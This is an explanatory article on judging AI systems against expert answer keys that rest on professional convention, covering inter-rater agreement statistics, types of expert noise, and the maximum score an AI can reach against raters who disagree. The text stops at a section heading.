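# Evaluating AI on judgments whose only answer key is professional convention

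## What does it mean for professional convention to be the answer key?

Developers usually test an AI system by giving it questions, comparing its answers with a list of correct ones and counting the matches. The list is easy to defend for arithmetic but harder to defend for much professional work, where it consists of the judgments of appraisers, medical coders, judges or examiners. Those judgments form the *reference standard*. They rest on *professional convention*, the guidelines, precedents, rubrics and habits by which a profession decides what counts as a correct judgment. An AI that departs from the reference standard may be wrong, may be following a different but acceptable practice, or may have noticed something the experts missed. Counting matches doesn't distinguish between these cases.

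### Four judgments

A homeowner wants to refinance a mortgage, and the lender needs to know what the house is worth, but the house isn't for sale. In the United States, the lender hires a licensed or certified appraiser, who finds recent sales of similar houses nearby, adjusts for differences such as a second bathroom, and arrives at, say, $412,000. The appraiser works under the Uniform Standards of Professional Appraisal Practice, which govern how to reach and report a value but do not supply the number. If the owner objects, the lender can pay for a second appraisal or ask the first appraiser to reconsider, but neither step uncovers a true figure.

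A hospital doctor discharges a patient with a note that ends "probable pneumonia". A medical coder turns the note into codes from ICD-10-CM, the American version of the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. The *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026), from the federal health agencies CMS and NCHS, sets the rules, which US law requires coders to follow. For a hospital inpatient, the coder must record pneumonia as if the doctor had established it. If the same words came from an outpatient visit, the coder could not record pneumonia and would code the cough or the fever instead. The doctor's statement that the patient has the condition is enough, so the coder does not assess the evidence behind it. A hospital auditor can change the code, an insurer can refuse to pay on it, and the hospital can appeal the refusal.

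James Snell, a landscaper in Alabama, sank a trampoline into a client's garden, with retaining walls and a wooden cap around the pit. A girl later fell and, according to her father's lawsuit, struck her face on the wood. Snell's insurer refused to defend him because the policy covered only injuries arising from "landscaping", a word it did not define. The trial court held that the everyday meaning of the word did not include installing trampolines. On appeal, Judge Branch (2024), in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company*, upheld the result without deciding what the word meant. Snell had answered "No" to a question on the application form about building recreational or playground equipment, and an Alabama statute makes the application part of the contract. The written rules in this case were the policy, the statute and earlier cases. A higher court could have reversed the ruling, although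 this was a federal case and the Alabama Supreme Court has final authority over Alabama contract law.

The fourth judgment is the score on a student's essay. A trained reader gives it a 4 on a scale from 1 to 6, using a rubric that describes each score in a few phrases. A second reader would have given it a 5. England's school examinations use other scales, but their rules on who can change a mark are unusually explicit. *Review of marking for GCSE, AS and A Level results* (2026), a guide from the national exams regulator, Ofqual, explains that a school can ask the exam board for an independent review, then appeal to the board, then apply to a service that checks only whether the board followed its own procedures. The reviewer does not simply mark the work again. For essay-type answers, one school's *Post Results Services and Appeals Policy* (2026) says the reviewer looks for a mark that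 "no reasonable examiner could properly have awarded". Ofqual's *Guidance on considering Marking Errors on a review or appeal* (2016) says that two assessors will often give the same answer different marks without either making a mistake. A reviewer must not replace one reasonable mark with another, partly because students who ask for reviews would then gain an advantage over those who do not. Under these rules, a reviewer would leave the essay's score at 4, and would also have left a 5 unchanged.

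### Three sources of correctness

A later event can make an answer correct or incorrect. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a surgical risk calculator built from the records of 1,414,006 patients. Each patient either died or did not, so the calculator's developers could check every prediction. An authority can also settle the answer, as the highest court does when it rules on a disputed point. When neither is available, the standard is the agreement of qualified people. Abou Mrad and colleagues contrast the calculator with a model that reads photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. Researchers validated that model against the majority decision of at least seven ophthalmologists.

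How much agreement is worth depends on whether there is a fact for people to converge on. Kucharski's *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?* compares two crowds. In 1907 Francis Galton reported on hundreds of guesses at the weight of an ox; they averaged 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. In 2020 a research team asked people to tag Reddit comments with emotions, and kept any tag that at least two annotators had chosen. Five annotators read the comment "Good because I've been waiting since September!" and gave five different answers. The team kept the tag "approval", which only two of the five had chosen, and there is no independent measurement, like the ox's weight, to check it against.

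The four fields draw on these sources in different proportions.

| | Later event | Authority | Agreement of qualified people |
|---|---|---|---|
| House valuation | A sale price, if the house sells soon | A court or tax tribunal, for its own purposes | Which sales are comparable, and how much to adjust |
| Diagnosis coding | Almost nothing | The official guidelines, then auditors and appeal bodies | What an unclear note supports |
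| Legal interpretation | Nothing | The highest court that rules on the point | Plain cases that nobody litigates |
| Essay scoring | Later grades, a loose check | The principal examiner, who sets the standard | What other trained readers would give |

Medical coding is unusual because the rules tie the code to the doctor's statement, not to the patient's actual condition. If tests a week later rule out pneumonia, the doctor was mistaken but the coder was not. In law, a later ruling is one more judgment on the same question, not an outcome like a test result. An authority can also leave the question open. In Snell's case, the only available label for "landscaping" is the trial court's reading.

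### Final but not infallible

An authority's ruling can be final and still be wrong. *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, chapter 7 of H. L. A. Hart's *The Concept of Law* (1961), illustrates this with a game. Players can keep score without an official by each applying the scoring rule as honestly as possible, and they mostly agree. Then they appoint a scorer whose rulings are final. If the scorer records a run when the batsman never moved, the run counts, but the scorer has still made a mistake. The scorer is supposed to apply the scoring rule, so "the score is what the scorer says it is" is true only about whose count stands.

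Hart imagines a different game, "scorer's discretion", whose only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses. The scorer in that game cannot be wrong, and a player who calls out the score can only be guessing what the scorer will announce. In ordinary cricket, a player who calls out the score is applying the same rule as the scorer, but without official standing. Adding appeals does not remove the risk of error, because a fallible person still has to make the final ruling. But if scorers ignore the rule often enough and the players go along with it, they are no longer playing cricket.

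The scorer can be wrong because the rule has a core of settled meaning. It also has an edge where its meaning is unsettled, which Hart calls its open texture. For example, a rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly covers a motor-car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Whoever made the rule had not thought of that case, and further rules of interpretation cannot settle every such case because they also contain general words. The official therefore has to make a choice, even if it is a well-reasoned one. *Hart on Judicial Discretion*, a scholarly reading of the chapter, points out that Hart grants judges discretion and denies only that this turns their work into scorer's discretion.

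The game helps distinguish two easily confused views of expert judgment. On the *estimation view*, experts estimate a hidden truth, each with some error, and pooling their answers cancels much of that error. On the *practice view*, expert practice makes an answer correct, and there is nothing further to estimate.

Valuation fits the estimation view best, because the house would fetch some price if it went on sale tomorrow, and appraisers who all agree could all be wrong about it. The view fits "probable pneumonia" poorly. No hidden fact about the patient explains why the phrase produces a pneumonia code on a ward but not in a clinic. The agencies chose that rule, much as a country chooses which side of the road to drive on, so the practice view is right here. Taken to its extreme, though, the practice view becomes scorer's discretion, and a hospital whose coders all ignored the guidelines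 would have no errors to find. On Hart's position, convention can make answers correct, and any single practitioner, including the last one in the chain of appeal, can still get them wrong.

A profession's rules are less useful for showing that the whole profession is wrong, because a mistake about the rules that everyone makes eventually becomes the new rule. But most professions also have a purpose outside their rules. Examiners, for example, want a score to reflect how well the student writes. If they all rewarded something else, they would agree with each other, but their scores would not serve that purpose.

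The difference between predicting the scorer and applying the rule matters in practice for an AI. Kucharski describes a language model that was trained on the emotion tags and matched the consensus better than 87% of the human annotators did. In Kucharski's view, the model had at best learned the researchers' rule for combining votes. It had no way to recover what the commenters felt.

### Reliability and validity

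*Reliability* is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when repeated under the same conditions. *Inter-rater reliability* is how far independent experts agree on the same case. Researchers summarise it with statistics such as kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. *Validity* is how far a judgment captures what it is supposed to capture. A measurement can be reliable without being valid, as when a bathroom scale always reads two kilograms heavy. But validity requires some reliability, because raters whose answers are mostly noise cannot be capturing much.

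*A study of hard-to-mark responses*, by Morin, Black and colleagues for Ofqual, reports an examiner's explanation that an answer of two and a half sides, in paragraphs and legible handwriting, often looks like a 5 out of 8 before anyone has read it. Only some examiners relied on such shortcuts, which made the marks vary more. If all of them had, they would have agreed more, but the marks would have measured length and handwriting.

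Pursuing agreement among raters can also do harm. Abou Mrad and colleagues warn that rubric designers may narrow a rubric to what raters can label reliably. Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger (*Proceedings of the Artificial Intelligence in Measurement and Education Conference (AIME-Con)*, 2025) argue that educational AI relies too heavily on inter-rater reliability and that researchers should also judge annotations by their impact.

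### Why experts disagree, and when they agree wrongly

Morin and colleagues worked with biology and English scripts that schools had sent back for review. In each of seven groups, experienced examiners marked half of 100 scripts from clean copies and reviewed the other half with the original marks showing. The groups then met to discuss the answers whose marks had differed, 64 in biology and 56 in English.

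Some of the disagreement came from slips. A *slip* is a judgment that the person who made it would withdraw if shown the case again, as when an examiner enters the wrong mark or misreads a critical word. Lapses of attention came up in only two of the English discussions. But examiners also misapplied the mark scheme fairly often, and some of them would presumably have withdrawn their marks once a colleague pointed to the instruction.

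A *policy difference* arises when two experts consistently apply different acceptable rules or thresholds. One biology candidate listed two correct features of fungal cells and two incorrect ones, a case the mark scheme did not cover. Some examiners ignored the incorrect features and gave 2 marks, while others took a mark off. On a longer answer, one examiner thought that ignoring the errors could lead to 6 marks, and another thought that penalising them could reduce the mark to 2.

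Raters' policies can involve much more than marking habits. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI replies to mental-health messages using the same rubric and instructions. Agreement was far below the usual minimum, and worst for suicide and self-harm. In interviews, the psychiatrists described coherent approaches that could not all be followed at once: putting safety first, keeping the person engaged, and attending to culture. Three raters is a small sample, and interviews cannot prove that every approach is sound. But the psychiatrists' scores differed in consistent directions, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale, which carelessness would not produce. Averaging the three scores may therefore describe a position that none of the psychiatrists holds.

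An *open case* has more than one answer that the convention permits. Suppose a candidate spells difficult words correctly but easy ones wrongly, and the rubric's bands rise from simple spelling to complex spelling. An examiner could defend a higher or a lower band, and without a policy for such essays might choose differently from one to the next. The boundary is not sharp. Morin and colleagues put both sorts of disagreement under "definitional uncertainty", where the mark scheme is too imprecise to decide between views, and found it in 48 of the 56 English responses. They had picked those responses for being hard to mark, so the share for ordinary essays could be far lower.

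*Shared bias* is an error that most experts make in the same direction, so their agreement hides it. Examiners who could see the original mark tended to stay with it, and their marks varied less than those of examiners working from clean copies, who marked some responses consistently higher or lower. This was partly by design, since reviewers were supposed to leave a legitimate mark alone, but Morin and colleagues still describe the earlier mark as an anchor. If that mark was off, the reviewers would be off in the same direction, and someone who saw only their marks would take the agreement as confirmation.

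### What an accuracy score does with all this

Accuracy is the number of cases on which the AI's answer matches the reference answer, divided by the total number of cases. The calculation uses the reference answer but not the reason for it. In an invented example, an AI matches the reference score on 70 of 100 essays. Of the other 30, the human grader mistyped the score on 3; on 9, the AI is consistently stricter about a point the rubric leaves open; on 10, the rubric allows either score; and on 8, the AI misread the essay. Its accuracy is 70%, the same as if it had misread all 30.

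Shared bias, by contrast, inflates the AI's score. If the graders gave too much credit for length on 12 of the 70 essays where the AI matched them, the AI was rewarded for copying their bias, and a system that judged those 12 on their merits would have agreed with the graders only 58% of the time.

Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three urologists read the same transcripts with the same guidelines. Their agreement about which of an AI auditor's warnings mattered was no better than fair, and the AI's measured accuracy depended on whose judgment served as the reference. *When Humans Can't Agree, Neither Can Machines* (2025) reports that AI graders also differ, with some language models scoring consistently harder than others across all students.

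Abou Mrad and colleagues propose sorting the criteria before scoring anything. Some criteria have a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a clinical note kept the instruction to seek emergency care. Disagreement about these signals an error, and further experts should settle it. Clinicians can reasonably differ on other criteria, such as whether the note is complete enough, so the evaluator should keep the spread of opinion and report where the AI falls within it. They also advise rechecking a random sample of cases where the AI and the clinicians agreed, since both may have made the same mistake.

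## How is agreement between experts measured, and what can the numbers hide?

Before scoring an AI against experts, an evaluator needs to know how often the experts agree with one another. The simplest measure is *percent agreement*, the share of cases on which two experts give the same answer. If two judges read 100 insurance disputes and reach the same result on 90, their agreement is 90%. Some of that agreement is luck, since two people answering yes or no by coin toss would match on about half the cases.

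### Kappa and the prevalence paradox

In 1960 Jacob Cohen published a coefficient that takes the luck out:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the share of cases on which the raters would agree if each kept their own proportion of yeses and noes but assigned them at random. Kappa is the agreement they achieved beyond chance, divided by the most they could have achieved beyond chance.

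Suppose each judge finds for the policyholder in 50 of the 100 disputes. Both find for the policyholder in 45 disputes, both find against in 45, and they disagree on the other 10. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.80.

Now suppose that almost every claim deserves to succeed. Both judges say yes to 90 disputes, each says yes alone to another 5, and they never both say no. They still agree on 90%. But each says yes 95% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, and kappa is −0.005 / 0.095, or about −0.05. This is called the *prevalence paradox*, in which raters can agree on nearly everything and still have a kappa near zero because one answer is much more common than the other.

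The low figure is meaningful because each judge said no five times but never about the same dispute, so nothing in the data suggests that they can pick out the bad claims. But for a policyholder who wants to know how often the two judges would give the same answer, the 90% is the right figure. The easiest remedy is to publish the counts for all four combinations of answers, or to report agreement separately for each answer. Here, when one judge says yes, the other agrees about 95% of the time, but when one says no, the other never agrees.

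When two pairs of judges agree equally often, kappa can be higher for the pair who differ more in how often they say yes, because their chance agreement is lower. Suppose each pair agrees on 60 of 100 disputes. If the judges in one pair say yes 60 and 70 times, their kappa is 0.13. If the judges in the other say yes 60 and 30 times, their kappa is 0.26.

### Scores, dollar amounts and lists of codes

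Plain kappa counts a 4 against a 5 as just as bad a mismatch as a 1 against a 6. For essay scores, researchers usually prefer *quadratic weighted kappa* (QWK):

QWK = 1 − (average squared gap between the two scores) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) squares the gap between two scores, so a gap of three points counts nine times as much as a gap of one. In an invented example, one reader scores 100 essays, giving 20 essays each score from 1 to 5, and a second reader always gives one point more. Percent agreement is zero and plain kappa is −0.19, but QWK is 0.80. That high QWK is reasonable if the aim is to rank the essays, but much less reassuring if 4 is the pass mark, because one essay in five would fail with the first reader and pass with the second.

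For amounts of money, and for scores from several raters, a common choice is the *intraclass correlation* (ICC). It uses variance, the average squared distance from the mean:

ICC = variance between cases / (variance between cases + variance between raters + leftover variance)

An ICC of 0.80 means 80% of the variation in the ratings comes from differences between the cases. A second version of the ICC leaves out the variance between raters. For the two essay readers, the formula above gives 0.80 and the second version gives a perfect 1, so anyone reading a study needs to know which version it used.

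The ICC also depends on how much the cases vary. Suppose appraisals of the same house have a standard deviation of $30,000. Across a city where house values have a standard deviation of $200,000, the ICC is 0.98. On a street where house values have a standard deviation of only $30,000, it is 0.50, even though the appraisers disagree by the same amount. A valuation study should therefore also report the typical percentage gap between two appraisals of the same house.

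*Krippendorff's alpha* has the most general form:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, even when some ratings are missing. Its measure of disagreement can be chosen to suit the data, such as whether two labels differ for categories or the squared difference for amounts. This makes it useful in law, where a dozen judges may each have read only some of the cases. Alpha estimates chance disagreement by pooling everyone's ratings and treating the raters as interchangeable, so a rater who is always stricter than the others will lower alpha.

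A medical coder produces a list of codes. *Jaccard similarity* compares two such lists:

Jaccard = codes on both lists / codes on either list

If one coder records pneumonia, hypertension and diabetes, and another records pneumonia, hypertension and asthma, they share two of the four codes they recorded between them, so the similarity is 0.50. Percent agreement would be useless here because ICD-10-CM has about 70,000 codes, and counting every code that both coders left out as a match would put agreement above 99.99%.

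| | What the expert produces | Suitable measure | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| House valuation | A dollar amount | ICC, with the typical percentage gap | A high ICC may only mean that the houses varied a lot |
| Diagnosis coding | A list of codes | Jaccard; kappa for a single yes-or-no code | The order of the codes, near misses, and conditions both coders overlooked |
| Legal interpretation | A category, such as covered or not covered | Kappa for two judges, alpha for a panel | Failure to agree on the rarer answer, if only percent agreement appears beside it |
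| Essay scoring | A score on an ordered scale | QWK or ICC | A steady gap in severity between readers |

### What counts as good agreement

Researchers often translate a coefficient into a word. On the best-known scale for kappa, which Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, values up to 0.20 are "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and above that "almost perfect". They based the cut-offs only on their own opinion. Fleiss called anything from 0.40 to 0.75 "fair to good". Social scientists who use alpha commonly discard data below 0.667. A value of 0.62 could therefore count as substantial, fair to good, or unusable.

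The verbal labels for kappa values also don't account for differences between tasks. Bakeman and colleagues calculated that raters who are each right 85% of the time would have a kappa of 0.49 with two equally common categories and 0.69 with ten. Their agreement would go from "moderate" to "substantial" because there were more categories, even though their accuracy was the same.

Labels still have practical uses. A cut-off chosen in advance makes it harder for researchers to call whatever result they get good enough, and comparing coefficients is reasonable when two studies used the same categories on similar cases. When critics call cut-offs arbitrary, the usual answer is to set the minimum according to how serious a wrong conclusion would be. A lower figure could then be acceptable in a trial of an essay-feedback tool than in a study that helps decide who graduates. Even so, a label is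 a poor substitute for the coefficient, its margin of error and the table of counts.

### Designing a reliability study

The experts have to rate the same cases without seeing one another's answers. In a Freakonomics podcast, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes a colleague who advised universities on admissions. One reader would write a grade on the front page of an applicant's essay and pass it to the next reader. The colleague suggested writing the grade on the back, and the staff answered that they "used to do it that way, but there was so much disagreement". Their agreement had gone up because the second reader could see the first grade, as happened with the reviewers whom Morin and colleagues studied. Agreement after a discussion has the same weakness, so researchers should calculate the coefficient from the ratings made beforehand. The raters should also not know whether a person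 or an AI produced the work.

Experts should rate some cases twice, with a gap long enough for them to forget their first answer. If an examiner gives the same essay a 4 in March and a 5 in May, part of the disagreement between examiners is only each examiner's own inconsistency. This inconsistency can be large. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an extract from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's 2021 book *Noise*, describes software developers who estimated the completion time of the same task on two separate days. Their two estimates differed by 71% on average.

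The choice of cases can change the result as much as the choice of experts. Suppose experts agree on 95% of ordinary cases and 60% of hard ones, and one case in ten is hard. Their agreement in normal work is 91.5%, but a study that filled half its sample with hard cases would report 77.5%. Oversampling hard cases is useful because they reveal the most about why experts differ, but researchers then have to weight them back to their normal share before reporting an overall figure.

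### Severity, pattern and occasion

A single coefficient doesn't distinguish between kinds of disagreement. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein use *noise* for the scatter among judgments that should be identical, and divide it into three parts. *Level noise* is difference in overall severity, such as one judge sentencing more harshly than another on average. *Pattern noise* is difference in how people respond to particular cases, as when a judge who is harsh on average is lenient with white-collar criminals. *Occasion noise* is variation in one person's judgments from one time to the next.

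An invented example shows how to separate them. Three examiners mark two essays out of 20.

| | Essay 1 | Essay 2 | Examiner's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner A | 9 | 11 | 10 |
| Examiner B | 8 | 16 | 12 |
| Examiner C | 13 | 15 | 14 |
| Essay's average | 10 | 14 | 12 |

The examiners' averages are 10, 12 and 14, and the variance of those averages, 2.67, is the level noise. If the examiners differed only in severity, A would mark each essay two points below its average, giving 8 and 12, B would give 10 and 14, and C would give 12 and 16. The actual marks differ from these by one or two points, and those differences have a variance of 2. Together, the two variances make 4.67, the total variance among the marks for each essay. Because each examiner marked each essay only once, the variance of 2 combines pattern noise and occasion noise. B's 8 for the first essay might reflect a lasting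 dislike of its style or a bad afternoon, and only a second marking could separate the two.

The three kinds of noise need different treatment. An exam board could correct A's severity by adding two points to each of A's marks, but that would not help with B. Slips show up as occasion noise, while a policy difference shows up as level or pattern noise because the expert would judge the same way again. Slides from the National Academies rank pattern noise as the largest of the three. If that holds for a given profession, adjusting for strict and lenient experts will not remove most of the disagreement.

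*Noise* draws on a 1981 study in which 208 federal judges set sentences for the same 16 invented cases. The mean sentence was seven years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by more than three and a half years on average (Wladawsky-Berger, 2021).

The book's best-known evidence comes from an insurance company whose managers wondered whether their underwriters, who set premiums, all worked in the same way. The company wrote the test cases. Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019) quotes Kahneman describing them as routine, realistic files on financial firms seeking insurance against fraud. About 50 underwriters each set premiums for the cases. For any two underwriters, the researchers divided the difference between their premiums by the average of the two. For example, the premiums of $9,500 and $16,700 in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our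 big problem noise* differ by $7,200, which is 55% of their $13,100 average.

That was also the typical result. According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021), the median difference was 55% for underwriters and 43% for claims adjusters, who estimate what a claim will cost. The company's executives had expected about 10%, which was also the median guess among 828 senior executives from various industries. Kahneman says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Conversation With Daniel Kahneman* that experience did not reduce the spread.

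Nobody had a correct premium to compare the quotes with. The audit could still measure how far the underwriters differed, but it could not show which of them priced well. The differences don't cancel out across customers, because a quote that is too high loses business and one that is too low loses money.

AI benchmarks have the same problem. In *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) had several people label questions about everyday situations and found both level and pattern noise, even under laboratory conditions. This noise shifted ChatGPT's estimated performance by more than 4 percent, which matters for how high a score any AI could reach.

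Kahneman doesn't think this scatter is random, though the word "noise" can suggest that it is. In the Freakonomics interview, he says that each judge has a particular way of thinking, and in that sense a particular bias. In Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, he defines noise as unwanted variability, and has in mind an organisation that wants to speak with one voice. An insurer plainly wants this, but it is harder to say whether a profession should. The psychiatrists who rated AI replies for Jafari and colleagues are a good test.

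### Three psychiatrists and one rubric

The panel had three psychiatrists. Rater A treated children and adolescents and had four years' experience, rater B treated adults and had thirteen years' experience, and rater C treated both groups, had eight years' experience and had a cultural orientation. The research team wrote messages that varied in clinical severity and in how openly the person described the problem, and four language models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) answered them. After a 90-minute training session with practice ratings, each psychiatrist independently scored all 360 replies without knowing which model had written them. The rubric had eight factors, each scored from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) using written descriptions of the scores. Two factors covered the severity and likelihood of harm. The others were correctness, relevance, active listening, empathy, practical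 usefulness, and "boundaries", meaning how clearly the reply conveyed an AI's limits and recommended professional help.

The ICC for a single rater ran from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening, below the usual minimum of 0.40. Pooled over all factors it was 0.269, so only about 27% of the variation in scores came from differences between the replies. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the pooled ICC to 0.525. The ICCs may be low partly because most replies were of similar quality, which would leave little variation to detect. The raters' overall averages lay between 3.6 and 4.2. A typical score was about half a point from the three raters' mean. This gap was 0.60 for replies about suicidal thoughts and hallucinations, and 0.46 for those about ADHD.

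Alpha for boundaries was −0.203, worse than chance. Jafari and colleagues interpret this as one rater scoring high when the others scored low, but a simpler explanation is that the disagreement is mostly level noise, a difference in the raters' average scores. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, while A's scores ranged over 3, 4 and 5. One rater who always gives 2 and another who always gives 4 would produce an alpha close to −1 without ever ranking two replies in opposite orders. They also report that when A gave a 4, C gave a 2 in 96% of cases, but this adds little because C gave a 2 to 92% of all replies.

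C's interview suggests that the disagreement did not come from confusion about the task. C gave high marks only to replies that explicitly reminded the user that they came from an AI and not from a professional, because an AI cannot know how isolated a user is or what help is within reach. A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and did not pose as therapy. A psychiatrist could defend either position, and each position matches the scores that expert gave. Across all eight factors, A scored higher than C in 52% of comparisons and lower in 15%.

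However, the rubric is partly to blame. It says a reply scores 2 if it has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment, and 4 if it clearly states the AI's role and gives a referral where needed. A reply with a sensible referral, no overstepping and no disclaimer fits neither description. Each psychiatrist's philosophy may have determined how they scored such replies, but a more precise rubric might have covered them. Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training would help, and warn that long discussion could produce conformity instead of independent judgment.

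Interviews are also weak evidence of causes. Kahneman told the Council on Foreign Relations that people readily give reasons for their choices but often make them up afterwards. Part of the argument for coherent philosophies also looks mistaken. Jafari and colleagues take C's high scores on the two harm factors, 4.73 and 4.78, to mean that C saw the most danger, in keeping with C's strictness elsewhere. But under the rubric, a 5 means no foreseeable harm. Either C considered the replies safer than the other two raters did, or C read the scale upside down, in which case the scores would reflect confusion rather than a philosophy. Since nobody rated a reply twice, the study also cannot separate settled views from passing ones. The case that the raters' philosophies differ is good on boundaries, where the scores closely fit the stated reasons, but much less certain on the other factors.

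### Why agreement cannot reveal a shared bias

Kahneman and colleagues compare judgment to target shooting. One team's shots cluster around the bull's-eye, and another's cluster just as tightly off to one side, perhaps because the sight on their shared rifle is bent. From the back of the target, where the bull's-eye isn't visible, an observer can measure how scattered each team's shots are but can't tell which team is on target.

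Every coefficient in this section is calculated only from the ratings, so it can measure how closely experts agree, but not whether they are right. If appraisers value a street of houses at around $400,000, the ICC is the same whether the houses would sell for $400,000 or $350,000. Refining the formula can't change this, because the ratings alone can't distinguish the two cases. Methods that infer each expert's competence from the pattern of agreement have to add an assumption about how experts' errors are related.

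Adding experts doesn't remove a bias they share. Average squared error equals the square of the bias plus the square of the noise. Kahneman expects that averaging the judgments of a dozen underwriters would remove nearly all the noise but leave all of the bias.

The ICC would even rise if every examiner marked by length, as some did in the study by Morin and colleagues. Suppose that essays differ in quality with a variance of 1, and that examiners' individual scatter also has a variance of 1. The ICC is then 0.50. Now suppose that every examiner also rewards length to the same degree, and that length is unrelated to quality and adds another 1 to the variance between essays. The ICC rises to 0.67, even though the marking has got worse.

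## What is the highest score an AI can reach against experts who disagree?

When expert judgments contain noise that nothing in the cases predicts, no AI can reproduce them all, so the highest attainable score is below the 1 that represents perfect agreement. An evaluator needs to know this maximum to judge whether an AI's score of 0.75 is poor or close to the best possible. An AI can exceed the agreement between two human raters, which researchers have often taken as the limit.

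### Deriving the ceiling

Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, derives the limit for essays that two raters have scored. The derivation uses classical test theory, a standard account of measurement error, which splits every score into two parts:

observed score = true score + error

The true score is the average score the essay would receive from all possible raters. The errors average zero and are unrelated to the true score and to each other.

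Suppose true scores have a variance of 1 across the essays, and each rater's errors also have a variance of 1. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true scores, so a single rater's reliability is 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.50. Two raters also correlate at 0.50, because their scores share only the true score.

The reference score is the mean of the two raters' scores. Averaging two independent errors halves their variance, so the mean has a reliability of 1 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.667.

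Now imagine an AI that predicts every true score perfectly. Its correlation with the reference score is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. The covariance is 1, since the errors are unrelated to the true scores. The standard deviations are 1 and √1.5, or 1.225. The correlation is therefore 1 / 1.225 = 0.816, which is the square root of 0.667:

ceiling = √(reliability of the mean)

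An AI with errors as large as one rater's, but independent of them, has the same covariance with the reference. Its own scores have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.414, so the correlation falls to 1 / (1.414 × 1.225) = 0.577. Uto calls this the human-like ceiling, although a less noisy AI can exceed it:

human-like level = √(single-rater reliability × reliability of the mean)

These figures are correlations, while essay researchers usually report QWK, which also penalises differences in mean and spread. Uto converts correlations to QWK by assuming that the AI's scores have the same mean and spread as the reference scores. This assumption introduces little error. In the example, an AI that output the true scores would have slightly too little spread and a QWK of about 0.80. Uto also simulated 1,000 essays on a scale from 0 to 10, with five levels of rater noise and 100 runs at each level.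 A perfect model's average QWK was always within 0.011 of the formula's prediction.

### How close essay-scoring systems come

Uto applied the formulas to two public datasets. ASAP contains school essays on eight prompts, and two raters scored each essay. ELLIPSE contains essays by English learners, and two raters from a pool of 26 scored each one on six traits, such as grammar and cohesion. Uto trained BERT, an older language model, on both datasets and added published results for two stronger systems, NPCR and MTAA.

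| Average QWK | ASAP | ELLIPSE |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling for a perfect model | 0.926 | 0.816 |
| Human-like level | 0.805 | 0.577 |
| Two raters with each other | 0.754 | 0.501 |
| BERT | 0.752 | 0.538 |
| Stronger system | 0.817 (NPCR) | 0.685 (MTAA) |

ELLIPSE almost exactly matches the worked example. MTAA was still 0.13 short of the ceiling, though taking the raters' 0.501 as the limit would suggest it had no room to improve. MTAA beat the human-like level on all six traits. NPCR beat that level on five of the eight ASAP prompts but fell below even the agreement between raters on two others, so the average hides how much its performance varied between prompts.

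The comparisons with the stronger systems are approximate. For five ASAP prompts, the dataset's final score is either the lower or the higher of the two raters' scores. Uto replaced that score with the mean of the two, while NPCR's developers apparently kept it. MTAA's developers divided the ELLIPSE essays differently. Uto also gives no margins of error for the ceilings.

### Agreeing with the average

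Each rater's judgments contain noise, and averaging their judgments cancels some of it. In the worked example, an AI exactly as error-prone as one rater therefore scores 0.577 against the raters' mean, while the raters score 0.50 against each other.

In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), an AI judge and four human annotators rated the same material. The judge's QWK with each annotator was between 0.53 and 0.58, about the same as the annotators' average of 0.53 with one another. Against the majority view of the four, the judge's QWK was 0.73, higher than for any pair of humans, even though its ratings were the same in both comparisons. *SciFigQual-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI rates scientific figures, reports a wider gap. Its AI agent came within one point of the raters' mean 93.4% of the time, while pairs of raters came within one point of each other 71.5% of the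 time. Its developers warn that scores against the mean do not show superhuman performance at checking captions.

A fairer comparison leaves out one expert at a time and scores both the AI and that expert against the rest. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) uses this design, which requires every expert to have judged every case. That requirement and problems with the published labels cut the sample from 716 cases to 78. Dermatologists had been less confident about those 78 than about the gradable cases that were excluded.

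The formula for the human-like level has also held up with many more raters. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (Uehara, 2026) used recordings of English learners that about 80 trained raters had scored for fluency. The raters correlated with one another at only 0.39 on average. The formula predicted that a single rater would correlate with the consensus at 0.60, and the measured figure was 0.62. Uehara's scoring system, which combines speech timing with a language model's judgment, correlated with the consensus at 0.82. That beats the 0.62, as the title claims, but the median rater reached 0.73, so a typical rater is harder to beat than the "single-human ceiling" implies. The system still did better than 81% of the raters.

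An AI that beats most individual raters in this way has a real advantage, because it estimates their collective view with less noise than a single rater would. That doesn't make it wiser than the raters, since it could reach the ceiling by learning only their collective view.

### When raters share their errors

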